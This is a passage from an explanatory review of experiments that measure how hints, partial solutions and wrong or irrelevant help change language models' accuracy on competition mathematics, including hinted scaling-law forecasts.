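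Solutions to both preparatory questions helped more than a solution to just one, even when another model had written them and some contained mistakes. Correct solutions to both helped most, raising the share of final questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved from 20.7% without any solutions to about 30%. The model still failed most of the final questions with the preparatory work done, so execution must have been a large part of its difficulty.

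These solutions fall somewhere between a hint and a partial solution, because they answer separate questions but the final proof may build directly on their results. The prompt also includes the earlier questions, which may help even without their solutions. The question about (3, 2) and (4, 4), for example, might suggest looking at alternating columns. Tu and colleagues did not test the earlier questions without their solutions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the suggested route and how much from the completed work.

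### Hints from large and small models

Since experts can't write a hint for every problem, *HintMR* (April 2026) tested three sources of automatic hints. One was GPT-5.2, a large model. Another was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on GPT-5.2's hints for 101 olympiad-style problems. The third was a small model without that training. Four other small models, or solvers, received the hints one at a time and extended their working after each. These are the average accuracies of the four solvers, calculated from the published counts:

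| Test set | Problems | No hints | GPT-5.2 | Trained small model | Untrained small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 75 | 38.7% | 62.3% | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| MATH | 74 | 62.5% | 79.1% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 29 | 10.3% | 44.0% | 22.4% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 15 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |

GPT-5.2's hints helped most on every test set, but on MATH the trained small model's hints came within about 2 points of them. The untrained model's hints lowered accuracy on NuminaMath and MATH, even though they came with the same step-by-step procedure, so working in several rounds does not explain the gains from better hints.

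The trained model wrote useful hints for problems that it mostly couldn't solve. It answered only 5 of the 29 AIME 2024 problems alone, but its hints raised the score of the same model without hint training from 6 to 10. That gain is on the edge of statistical significance, but the trained model's hints raised the scores of all four solvers on this test set.

In the best result, GPT-5.2's hints raised the same solver from 6 correct answers to 20 on the 29 problems, a gain of about five standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample is small, and the researchers slightly favoured hints by dropping a 30th problem whose hints were consistently ambiguous. On the 15 problems of AIME 2025, GPT-5.2's hints added at most two correct answers for any solver, too few to support a conclusion.

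A greater concern is that the hints may leak the solution. GPT-5.2 wrote them with the reference solution in its prompt for every problem except those of AIME 2025. It wrote an average of 12 hints per AIME 2024 problem, and a dozen hints in order can amount to an outline of the whole solution even if none of them states the answer. The researchers checked that no hint directly revealed the answer, but not how much of the solution the full set revealed.

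AIME 2025 provides a rough comparison, because GPT-5.2 had only the final answers to those problems. Without hints, the solvers scored about equally badly on both exams. GPT-5.2's hints raised their average by 34 points on AIME 2024 but by only 5 on AIME 2025, as you would expect if much of the benefit came from the reference solutions. But with so few problems, the 2025 ones may by chance have been harder to give useful hints for. GPT-5.2 could presumably also have solved some of them itself, so it may not have needed a reference solution for those.

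The trained small model wrote its hints without access to a solution, so they avoid this kind of leakage. Its gains of 10 to 15 points on the three larger test sets are therefore the better estimate of how much hints can improve accuracy on a problem nobody has solved yet.

Even these gains may depend on an unusually weak baseline. The solver that went from 6 to 20 correct answers is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. It scored 13.3% on AIME 2025 without hints in HintMR, whereas *From Harm to Help* reported 42.0% on AIME for the same model. In HintMR it wrote only about 900 tokens per problem, very few for a model trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers also compressed the models' weights to 4 bits where they could. The hints may have helped partly by making up for reasoning that the setup had cut short.

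### Hints for formal proofs

A hint in ordinary language may be harder to use when the answer has to be in a formal language such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (August 2026) tested hints on university-level problems with theorem statements in Lean. The hints gave the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about which theorem or strategy was most useful for each problem.

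One problem concerns a random walk, which moves up by 1 with probability p and down by 1 otherwise, where p is not ½. It asks for a proof of a formula for the average number of steps τ until the walk first reaches a level a below zero or b above it. The hint is the optional stopping theorem. It says, under certain conditions, that if a quantity's expected value doesn't change from step to step, its expected value at the stopping time equals its starting value. The solver still has to find suitable quantities:

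- With S as the current level and r = (1 − p)/p, the quantity r^S gives the probability of stopping at a, which is (1 − r^b)/(r^a − r^b).
- That probability gives the average level at which the walk stops, E(S_τ).
- The quantity S − (2p − 1)n, where n is the number of steps so far, shows that E(S_τ) = (2p − 1)E(τ), which gives the formula.

This kind of hint resembles a concept, since the theorem applies to many problems, but someone has chosen it for this one.

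The hints helped two general models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, write more correct Lean proofs. But they substantially lowered the scores of Goedel-Prover-SFT and Goedel-Prover-DPO, two provers trained specifically to write Lean. Without hints, R1 and the two provers each solved about 11% of the problems, and V3.2 solved 5%.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that informal advice interferes with the proof patterns that specialised models have learned. The multiple-choice results support a related explanation, that these provers are poor at using mathematics written in ordinary language. The provers chose the right theorem about 20% of the time, which is close to chance with five options, while V3.2 chose it 75% of the time and R1 52%. A hint that names the optional stopping theorem helps little if a model can't connect the name to the problem.

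The hint may also have hurt the provers' performance just by making the prompt unlike those in their training. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead would test this, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

Hints about research-level Lean have had less effect. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 645 tasks from projects that translate research papers into Lean. The models had to write a definition, a theorem statement or a proof that fitted the existing code. The Lean version often has to differ from the source paper, for example by stating an assumption that the paper leaves implicit. When the prompt included labels for the kinds of difference involved, scores changed by only a few points, in no consistent direction.

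The labels, such as "hypothesis change", came from a list of 17. A label like this indicates that an assumption will differ but does not identify it, so the model still has to choose what to write. Khaitan and colleagues had more success training a model on examples of the finished Lean code, which raised its proof completion from 11.2% to 20.4%.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Mao and colleagues concluded that stronger models benefit more from hints. In CHAMP, averaged over the six pairs of prompts, hints raised accuracy by 8.5 to 11.6 points for the four strongest models and by at most 3.1 points for the other six models. The strongest models also had fewer failures to correct. Hints fixed a net 15–19% of those failures, compared with about 4% or less of the weaker models' failures.

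One reason may be that a hint usually helps with only part of a solution. Suppose a solution has five steps, and a hint raises a model's chance of getting each one right from 40% to 64%. The model's chance of completing all five rises from 1% to 11%. If a hint raises a weaker model's chance on each step from 16% to 39%, its chance of completing all five stays below 1%. The two models improve about equally on each step, but only the stronger one gains much in final accuracy.

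In ACADREASON, methodology hints raised DeepSeek-V3's checklist score by 22.6 points and GPT-5's by 23.8. But DeepSeek-V3's pass rate rose by only 2 points, from 2% to 4%, while GPT-5's rose by 18. Here too, whether stronger models appear to benefit more from hints depends on the measure.

The pattern can also reverse when the problems are easier. In HintMR, the same four solvers received GPT-5.2's hints on two test sets of about the same size:

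| Solver | NuminaMath, alone | Gain from hints | MATH, alone | Gain from hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | +32.0 | 75.7% | +9.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0% | +25.3 | 64.9% | +17.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.7% | +25.3 | 52.7% | +18.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 21.3% | +12.0 | 56.8% | +20.3 |

On olympiad-style problems from NuminaMath, the strongest solver gained most and the weakest gained least, but on MATH the strongest gained least. Each score comes from a single run on about 75 problems, so the differences on MATH could be chance. The formula for the gain does predict this reversal, though. A model gains little from a hint if it can't carry out the suggested approach or would have solved the problem anyway, so its gain should be largest on problems that are moderately hard for it.

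In HiMath, Tu and colleagues infer that model size does not drive the gains from hints, because they found no significant difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B or between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. However, their tests compared the models' accuracies, not how much each one gained. The confidence intervals also extend to about 10 points in favour of one model, so even the accuracies could differ considerably.

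How much hints raise the strongest models' accuracy depends largely on the choice of problems. A model that solves 95% of a test set without hints can gain at most 5 points from them. GPT-5's 18-point gain in pass rate on ACADREASON was possible because it failed 84% of the questions without hints.

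## Partial solutions and how accuracy rises with the amount revealed

A hint suggests what to do, while a partial solution also includes some of the work. Accuracy should approach 100% once a model has seen nearly the whole solution, so it is more useful to measure how accuracy rises as more is revealed. If the first few lines are enough, the model probably had trouble getting started, but if accuracy rises only near the end, the model probably couldn't carry out the remaining steps even after being shown how to begin.

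### The early tests

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters on MATH problems, then gave it problems with part of the solution and had it state the final answer immediately. It solved about 6% of the problems with no help and about 40% when it saw the whole solution except the answer. Some solutions still leave real work at that point, but many do not, such as one that stops at the sum 1 + 6.

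Being given correct steps helped GPT-2, but when a larger version with 1.5 billion parameters wrote out its own solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that early mistakes caused errors in the later steps.

In CHAMP, models could write out the rest of the solution. Mao and colleagues gave them the first third of the steps or the first two thirds:

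| Model | Problem alone | One third | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.9% | 14.8% | 21.5% |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 14.1% | 15.9% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 18.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.7% | 25.2% | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.5% | 33.7% | 40.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 36.7% | 47.0% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.8% | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4 | 41.9% | 53.7% | 65.6% |
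| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.1% | 61.5% | 67.0% |

On average, revealing the first third of the solution raised accuracy by about 4.5 points, and revealing the second third raised it by about 8.5 more. Mistral 7B solved seven fewer problems with a third of the solution than with none, but a drop that small could be due to chance.

The first third of the solution helped about as much as the hints. Average accuracy was 32.4% with the first third and 32.2% with hints, and the two scores were within 2 points for each of the four strongest models. In Mao and colleagues' example, an inequality, the first two of the six solution steps carry out the squaring that the hint suggests. The opening of a solution may therefore help mainly by revealing the approach, while later steps help by completing some of the work. The comparison is rough, though, because some hints concern later steps.

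Partial solutions also changed the gaps between models. GPT-4 was 16 points behind GPT-4 Turbo when given only the problem, but only 1 point behind when given two thirds of the solution as well, so the two seem to have been about equally good at finishing a solution. Llama 2 7B still failed almost 90% of the problems when given two thirds of the solution.

### Three ways to reveal a solution gradually

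In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues varied the amount of help much more finely. They wanted to forecast how well a large model would do from the scores of smaller, cheaper ones. On a hard test the small models all score near zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate, but with part of a solution they begin to get some problems right. The amount of help is the hint level, H. They varied it in three ways:

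- Truncation puts the first part of a reference solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model receives the first 30%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but replaces randomly chosen words with a placeholder. At H = 0.3, 30% of the words remain.
- Logit mixing leaves the model's prompt alone and changes how it picks each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. This method adds H times the scores of a stronger model, the teacher, to the model's own. H can exceed 1, and at very high levels the teacher in effect writes the solution.

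The researchers applied truncation and masking at eleven levels, from 0 to 1. They tested Delphi, a series of base models from 447 million to 25 billion parameters, on 256 GSM8K problems. They also tested four families of instruction-tuned and reasoning models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3) on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and all but Qwen3.5 on the 60 AIME problems of 2025 and 2026.

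Average accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level for every model. Masking raised accuracy steadily over the whole range, but truncation raised it little until most of the solution was visible.

A small made-up problem suggests why. A shop has three boxes of 12 pens and 8 loose pens, and it sells half of them. The solution, without its answer, has 20 words and symbols:

Three boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 pens. With 8 loose pens, that makes 44. Half of them is

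At H = 0.5, truncation leaves the first sentence and the word "With". Masking might leave this:

Three … … 3 … 12 = … pens. … 8 … … that … 44. Half … them …

Knowing the number 44 nearly solves the problem. With masking, it has a 50% chance of being visible at H = 0.5 and an 80% chance at H = 0.8. With truncation, it is hidden below H = 0.8 and visible from there on. Masking can therefore reveal late results at any level, while truncation hides them until near the end. Truncation also leaves whole steps for the model to do, and a weak model seldom gets several in a row right.

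### Removing the answer

A reference solution that states the answer would spoil the experiment, especially with masking, because H would then be little more than the probability that the model sees the answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 solve each AIME problem until they had ten correct solutions, and GPT-5.4 supplied solutions for a few problems that Claude rarely solved. Claude then rewrote each solution to stop before the final step and never give the answer. They did the same for Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-5.5 solving the problems and Claude Opus 4.7 rewriting the solutions.

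They then searched the rewritten text for the answers. The answer appeared as a string of characters in 19 of the 600 AIME solutions and 158 of the 1,760 solutions for Humanity's Last Exam. On inspection, only 4 of the AIME solutions and 2 of the Humanity's Last Exam solutions stated it as the answer. In the rest it appeared incidentally, for instance as part of a larger number or as a quantity in the problem, though some of these had it as the value just before the final step, which is close to a leak.

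The procedure for GSM8K was less strict. The researchers used the solutions that come with the test and deleted the line with the final answer. For truncation, they also hid the answer wherever else it appeared, but they describe no such step for masking. A masked solution could therefore still show the answer in its last calculation. Copying that answer may explain part of the steady rise in accuracy on GSM8K, but it can't explain much of the similar rise on Humanity's Last Exam.

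A control condition shows what pure leakage would look like. Suppose a model that scores a by itself receives the correct answer with probability H and otherwise works alone. Its accuracy is then

H + (1 − H)a.

When the effect of help depends only on a model's unaided score, two models that both score zero alone will have identical accuracy at every hint level, even if one is much closer to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues found this kind of help useless for forecasting and proved that it can't improve a forecast. Partial solutions are informative because models that score zero alone differ in how well they use them.

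### The exchange rate between help and scale

Larger models and higher hint levels both raise accuracy, and van Adrichem and colleagues combined the two in one formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the model's scale, measured as the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count or its training compute. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A is the upper limit of accuracy, and L is the lower limit of the curve. F is a floor, the accuracy of models too weak to have started improving. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ determine how strongly scale and help raise accuracy, and β₃ shifts the whole curve. All six constants come from fitting the formula to the measured scores.

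Above the floor, accuracy depends on C and H only through the sum β₁C + β₂H. Raising the hint level H by one unit adds β₂ to this sum, as does raising C by β₂/β₁. Since C is a logarithm, one extra unit of hint level has the same effect on accuracy as multiplying compute or parameters by 10 to the power β₂/β₁.

With the illustrative coefficients β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6, β₃ = −46, A = 0.9, L = 0 and F = 0.02, the exchange rate β₂/β₁ is 6/2 = 3. Revealing a full solution without its answer therefore has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 1,000, and revealing half a solution has the same effect as multiplying it by about 32.

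| Training compute | H = 0 | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 2% | 24% | 79% |
| 10²²·⁵ FLOPs | 24% | 79% | 89% |
| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 79% | 89% | 90% |

The smallest model, given half a solution, does as well as an unaided model with 32 times its compute. This equivalence makes it possible to forecast larger models' accuracy from small ones. The smallest model's unaided score of 2% is almost no use for this, but its scores with help show where it lies on the curve. One can estimate the curve's constants from a few small models at several hint levels, then set H to 0 to predict a larger model's unaided accuracy.

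How much help a smaller model needs to match a larger one's score depends on the test, the model family and the kind of help. A smaller model that reaches that score with half a solution in its prompt has not gained the larger model's ability to solve new problems.

### How good the forecasts were

Across all the model families and tests, hinted scaling laws had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard curve fitted only to unaided scores. The standard curve did worst when the small models all scored near zero. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly 100% of the AIME problems. The model actually solved 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

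On GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to predict the score of the largest Delphi model, which was trained with 10²³ FLOPs. They used only models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute, and their forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. The standard curve's forecast was 13 points too low.

The main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored zero without help or every model scored above zero. Both kinds are poor tests of the method, but a standard curve should do well on families where every model scored above zero, and leaving them out removes those cases. Within this selection, the average of the masking and truncation forecasts beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 cases.

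The formula fits less well in several places:

- It missed the measured accuracies by an average of 3.1 points for masking and 3.3 for truncation. Separate curves for each model and hint level missed by less than 2, although they needed at least 42 constants instead of six.
- Near the floor, the exchange rate on GSM8K was not constant. Masking raised the accuracy of the smaller Delphi models by similar amounts whatever their size.
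- In long-range forecasts for Delphi, masking gave predictions that were too low and truncation gave ones that were too high. Averaging them worked well here, but the errors may not cancel for other models.
- With logit mixing, small Qwen2.5 models sometimes scored higher than large ones on AIME. Their own preferences between tokens were weaker, so the same H gave the teacher more influence. Rescaling the teacher's scores largely fixed this, but the researchers chose the correction after seeing the problem.
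- Results depended on averaging over several training runs. With one run per Delphi size, the average error of the logit-mixing forecasts was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

Only Delphi was designed as a series of models that differ in scale alone. Models within the other families may also differ in their training, so some of the errors may come from those differences rather than from the formula.

### The smallest portion that is enough

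Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, looked for the smallest useful portion of a solution to each problem. They used two versions of Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model. The reasoning model first wrote a long chain of thought, which they divided into episodes at words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". They then gave the instruction-tuned model the problem with no episodes, with the first one, with the first two and so on. The minimum effective hint is the smallest number of episodes that leads to a correct answer:

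K* = min{k : M(x, e₁, …, eₖ) = y},

where M is the instruction-tuned model, x the problem, e₁ to eₖ the first k episodes and y the correct answer.

Fan and colleagues measured how much reasoning each problem requires so that they could train the reasoning model to write less. On three sets of competition problems, including AIME 2024 and 2025, the instruction-tuned model solved 36–50% of the problems without help. With partial chains of thought, it solved others using 27.5% of the episodes and 11.9% of the tokens. Most of the useful material came early, and the model solved 90% of the problems that needed help within the first 25 episodes.

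For 68–75% of the problems, the model answered correctly after seeing some number of episodes but failed at some point when it saw more. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few pivotal episodes matter more than length, and that extra episodes can distract the model.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. A model with a 90% chance of success at each of ten successive lengths will fail at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if no episode distracts it. Some chains of thought may also have been wrong. The reasoning model's own accuracy on the three sets was about 78%, 71% and 39%, so unless Fan and colleagues left out its failures, more than a third of the chains ended in a wrong answer. Revealing more of such a chain could easily turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

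K* itself is also likely to be too low, because the search stops at the first correct answer. A model with a constant 10% chance of solving a problem would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 further attempts, even if the episodes didn't help. The search would record the length at which the model first succeeded as the minimum effective hint. Repeating the attempt several times at each length and requiring, say, 80% success would give a more reliable minimum.

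Fan and colleagues don't describe a step for removing answers from the chains of thought either. Reasoning models often produce an answer and then check it, so a long enough portion of the chain may contain the answer. This matters less for the short early portions that made up most of the minimum hints.

### Smooth averages and erratic problems

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured accuracy on single problems much more precisely. They stopped a model's own solution at many points, had the model continue 128 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer, a rate they call the potential. With 128 continuations, the standard error of this rate is at most 4.4 percentage points, so random sampling can't explain a sharp drop.

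Sharp drops occurred all the same, even in solutions that ended correctly. These are the shares of correct AIME 2024 solutions that showed each pattern:

| Model | Steady rise | Sharp rise | Sharp drop | Rise only at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
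| Qwen3 0.6B | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

In one problem about a box, Qwen2.5 7B tried the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which was true but gave too weak a bound, and the chance of success fell. It rose when the model identified two sides of the box that should be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The rises at the very end came mostly from lucky guesses, because the earlier reasoning had not brought the model any closer to the answer.

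Bachmann and colleagues also proved that, among a model's correct solutions, the average potential never falls as the solution gets longer. A small example shows how this is compatible with sharp drops. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. Its first step is equally likely to be a good one, which raises the chance to 80%, or a bad one, which lowers it to 20%. Of the attempts that end correctly, 80% began with the good step and 20% with the bad one. Their average potential after the first step is

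0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%,

which is higher than the initial 50%. Yet in one correct solution out of five, the chance fell from 50% to 20% before the model recovered.

The general proof uses the same idea. If p is the chance of success after some portion of an attempt, the average of p among attempts that end correctly is E(p²)/E(p), where E is the average over all attempts. Measuring p later in each attempt leaves E(p) unchanged and either spreads out the values of p or leaves them as they are, so E(p²) can't fall, and neither can the ratio.

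This proof covers only solutions that the model wrote itself. In the experiments of van Adrichem and colleagues, other models or people wrote the solutions, and the smooth curves come from averaging over many problems. If revealing another tenth of the solution turns 15 problems in 100 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 10 points, and the curve shows only that net gain. Sudden jumps also average out when they come at different places in different solutions. A smooth curve is therefore a sound basis for forecasting a test score, but it doesn't show that revealing 60% of a solution is better than revealing 50% on any particular problem.

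When most of the difficulty lies in one step, a short extract can be enough. One AIME problem from 1989 asks for √(31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1). It looks like a long multiplication, but

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²,

so with n = 28 the root is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20% of a stronger model's solution was enough to raise the accuracy of weaker models on AIME, including on problems they had not solved before. For example, Qwen3 0.6B improved with partial solutions from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer.

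That early gain contrasts with the late rise under truncation in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, perhaps because the models differed in how well they could finish a partial solution. Delphi models with less than 10²² FLOPs of training scored at most 12% on GSM8K even with a whole truncated solution, so an insight in its opening lines could hardly have helped them. The studies also supplied the help differently. Bachmann and colleagues had the model continue the partial solution as if it were its own, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues put it in the prompt.

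### Finishing a solution and finding one

A model given a partial solution may answer correctly because it copies an answer stated there, continues the reasoning, or could have solved the problem without help. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated copying from continuing. They cut each chain of thought from three stronger reasoning models into ten parts and gave four weaker models increasingly long portions. The weaker models had to answer at once in one condition and could continue reasoning in the other.

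With the complete chain of thought, the weaker models came within 0.2 points of the stronger ones on AIME, on average, although one of them, Qwen3 0.6B, solved only 16% of the problems alone. Most of that improvement could be copying. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first successes on a problem came only after the correct answer had appeared in the visible text, but when they could go on reasoning, 88% came before it appeared.

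The second figure shows that copying does not account for all the successes, but it probably overstates how much the partial solutions contributed. Qwen3 1.7B, another of the weaker models, solved 46% of the AIME problems alone, so many of its early successes may not have depended on the text it received. In the 2021 study, GPT-2 had to answer at once and could not continue the work, so its 40% measured how well it could read an answer off a nearly complete solution.

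Measuring how much a partial solution helps requires knowing how accurate the model is without one. *PS-PPO* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continuing from the first half of its own solution, succeeded at least 80% of the time on 73% of 500 MATH problems. It doesn't compare this with starting from scratch, so the result doesn't show how much the first half helped. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) makes this comparison for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH problems that it could solve. Starting from scratch and taking the most common of eight answers gave 87.6% accuracy. Starting from the first 10% of an earlier attempt raised this by 1.4 points, and starting from the first half raised it by 6.4. The model would therefore have solved most of these problems without a partial solution.

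Even a large gain over the unaided score shows only that the model can complete a partial solution. Suppose a model solves 2% of a set of problems alone and 60% when given the first third of each solution. It can evidently complete many of the solutions, but it hardly ever produces a usable first third itself. It may not find the right approach, or it may find it and then make an error in the opening steps. A hint that only names the approach can help distinguish these cases. If the hint raises accuracy to 55%, choosing the approach was the main obstacle. If it raises accuracy to only 5%, most of the partial solution's benefit came from the steps already worked out.

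Finishing is not always the easy part. In an AIME problem that Bachmann and colleagues analysed, Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop for t minutes. At s kilometres per hour the outing takes 4 hours, and at s + 2 it takes 2 hours and 24 minutes. The problem asks how long it takes at s + ½. Subtracting the two times gives

9/s − 9/(s + 2) = 1.6,

so s = 2.5. The walk at that speed takes 3.6 hours, which leaves 24 minutes for coffee. At 3 kilometres per hour the whole outing takes 3 hours and 24 minutes, or 204 minutes. Most people would find the first part harder, but when a small Qwen2.5 model had correctly worked out s, its chance of success had risen only slightly. It was more likely to go wrong in working out t and adding up the time.

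Models can also rank differently on the two abilities. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven weak models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of the AIME problems alone, showed them the first part of each solution, and ranked them on one attempt per problem. This ranking agreed best with the models' unaided ranking when they saw 70% of the solution, and much less when they saw all of it except the answer, perhaps because the final step has little to do with solving the rest. But on Humanity's Last Exam, agreement kept improving up to the full solution, so the best amount to reveal for predicting the unaided ranking depends on the test.

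## Wrong, irrelevant or unneeded help

If a wrong hint lowers a model's accuracy, the hint must have influenced the model. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have ignored the hint, or it may have detected the error and solved the problem without the hint. Testing the same model with good hints can separate these cases. If good hints raise its accuracy and bad ones don't lower it, the model is probably distinguishing between them. If neither kind changes its accuracy, the model is ignoring the hints or can't use them.

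A weak model also has little accuracy to lose. Suppose a model solves a share a of the problems alone. When the prompt supplies a final answer, the model adopts it with probability u, whether it is right or wrong. Its accuracy is then

a + u(1 − a) with right answers, and a(1 − u) with wrong ones.

Suppose a model solves 10% of problems unaided and adopts a supplied answer 50% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Right answers then raise its accuracy by 45 percentage points, while wrong answers lower it by 5.

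### Wrong final answers

Marioriyad and colleagues supplied right and wrong answers for 100 AIME problems. GPT-4o solved 17 without a supplied answer. It solved 46 when the prompt attributed the right answer to a respected professor, and 68 when the prompt presented it as restricted data left in by mistake. By the formula, u was about 35% for the professor and 61% for the leak. If GPT-4o had trusted wrong answers as much as right ones, it would have solved about 11 problems with the professor's wrong answers and 7 with the leaked ones. It solved 17 and 9, so it may have been more sceptical of the professor's wrong answers than of the right ones, but a gap of six problems in 100 could be chance.

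Some of the wrong answers were easy to reject because they were outside the range of AIME answers. The researchers made the wrong answers by multiplying the right answer by a random factor between 0.1 and 10 and adding or subtracting up to 100, so 400 could become 2,030.

The published accuracies also leave out most of the harm to Gemini 2.0 Flash, because they count only responses in the required format. Among those responses, the professor's wrong answers lowered its accuracy from 68.5% to 62.9%. But valid responses fell from 73 to 35, so correct ones fell from 50 to 22. Each response had a limit of 3,000 tokens, and Gemini may have reached the limit while reconciling its own result with the professor's.

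### Misleading concepts in CHAMP

An irrelevant theorem is unhelpful but true, unlike a wrong answer, which contradicts the correct solution. In CHAMP, Mao and colleagues replaced each useful concept with a random one from the same branch of mathematics, excluding more general forms of the right concept, which might have helped.

| Model | No concept | Misleading concept | Change | Change when the prompt also had hints |
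|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.1% | 51.9% | −6.2 | −6.6 |
| GPT-4 | 41.9% | 39.3% | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.8% | 35.6% | −2.2 | −4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 36.7% | 32.2% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.5% | 27.8% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.1% | 20.7% | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 18.1% | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 14.1% | 19.3% | +5.2 | +4.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.9% | 12.6% | +0.7 | +0.7 |
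| Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 9.3% | +0.8 | −0.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by about two standard errors, and its baseline score may have been high by chance. But its accuracy fell by about as much when the prompt included hints, and that comparison uses a different baseline run. The four strongest models lost accuracy in all eight comparisons, by about 4 points on average, while the other six hardly changed on average. Misleading concepts therefore probably reduced the stronger models' accuracy.

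The true harm may be slightly larger, because a random concept can turn out to be useful. The inequality problem in the introduction to CHAMP above asks for a comparison of √((a+c)(b+d)) with √(ab) + √(cd). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is not among the concepts attached to that problem, gives

(a + c)(b + d) ≥ (√(ab) + √(cd))²

in a single step. If the random draw produced a theorem like this, the "misleading" concept would be better than the right one.

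PaLM 2 and the two Llama 2 models scored higher with misleading concepts. Mao and colleagues infer that these models are unlikely to understand the information and act on it. The Llama 2 results are weak evidence for or against this, since each model solved just two more problems out of 270. These models also had few correct answers to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall, and a misleading theorem can't make a lucky guess wrong. Their small gains from correct concepts and hints are better evidence that they couldn't use such information.

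PaLM 2's gain of 14 problems is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is at least as strong statistically as GPT-4 Turbo's loss. If the gain is real, the extra text changed PaLM 2's answers but probably didn't improve its mathematics. The model produced almost no fully correct solutions in the hand-graded sample, and even with misleading concepts it scored below CHAMP's guessing rate. The added concept may have made it give a common answer more often.

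### Adversarial hints and hints for another problem

Mao and colleagues did not test misleading hints, expecting that a hint for the wrong problem would look like nonsense. Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Give me a hint*, tested exactly that. They took 100 MATH problems from each of the seven subjects and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a hint for each, after showing it the problem and the final answer. They compared the right hint with two bad ones:

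- an adversarial hint, which is a wrong hint for the same problem, made for instance by changing signs or reordering steps;
- a random hint, which belongs to an unrelated problem.

One problem asks for the coefficient of x⁸ in (x − 1)⁹, which is −9. The right hint is to expand the expression with the binomial theorem. An adversarial hint might give the second term the wrong sign, which leads to the answer 9. A random hint might be to use the formula for a geometric series.

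| Model | Problem alone | Right hint | Adversarial hint | Random hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 76.6% | 79.1% | 74.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.6% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 66.9% | 56.3% | 63.7% |
| Mathstral 7B | 57.7% | 58.9% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 57.4% | 61.4% | 50.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 55.7% | 51.4% | 48.6% | 19.7% |
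| Qwen2-7B (base) | 52.0% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B Instruct | 51.1% | 56.6% | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 33.1% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 23.1% |
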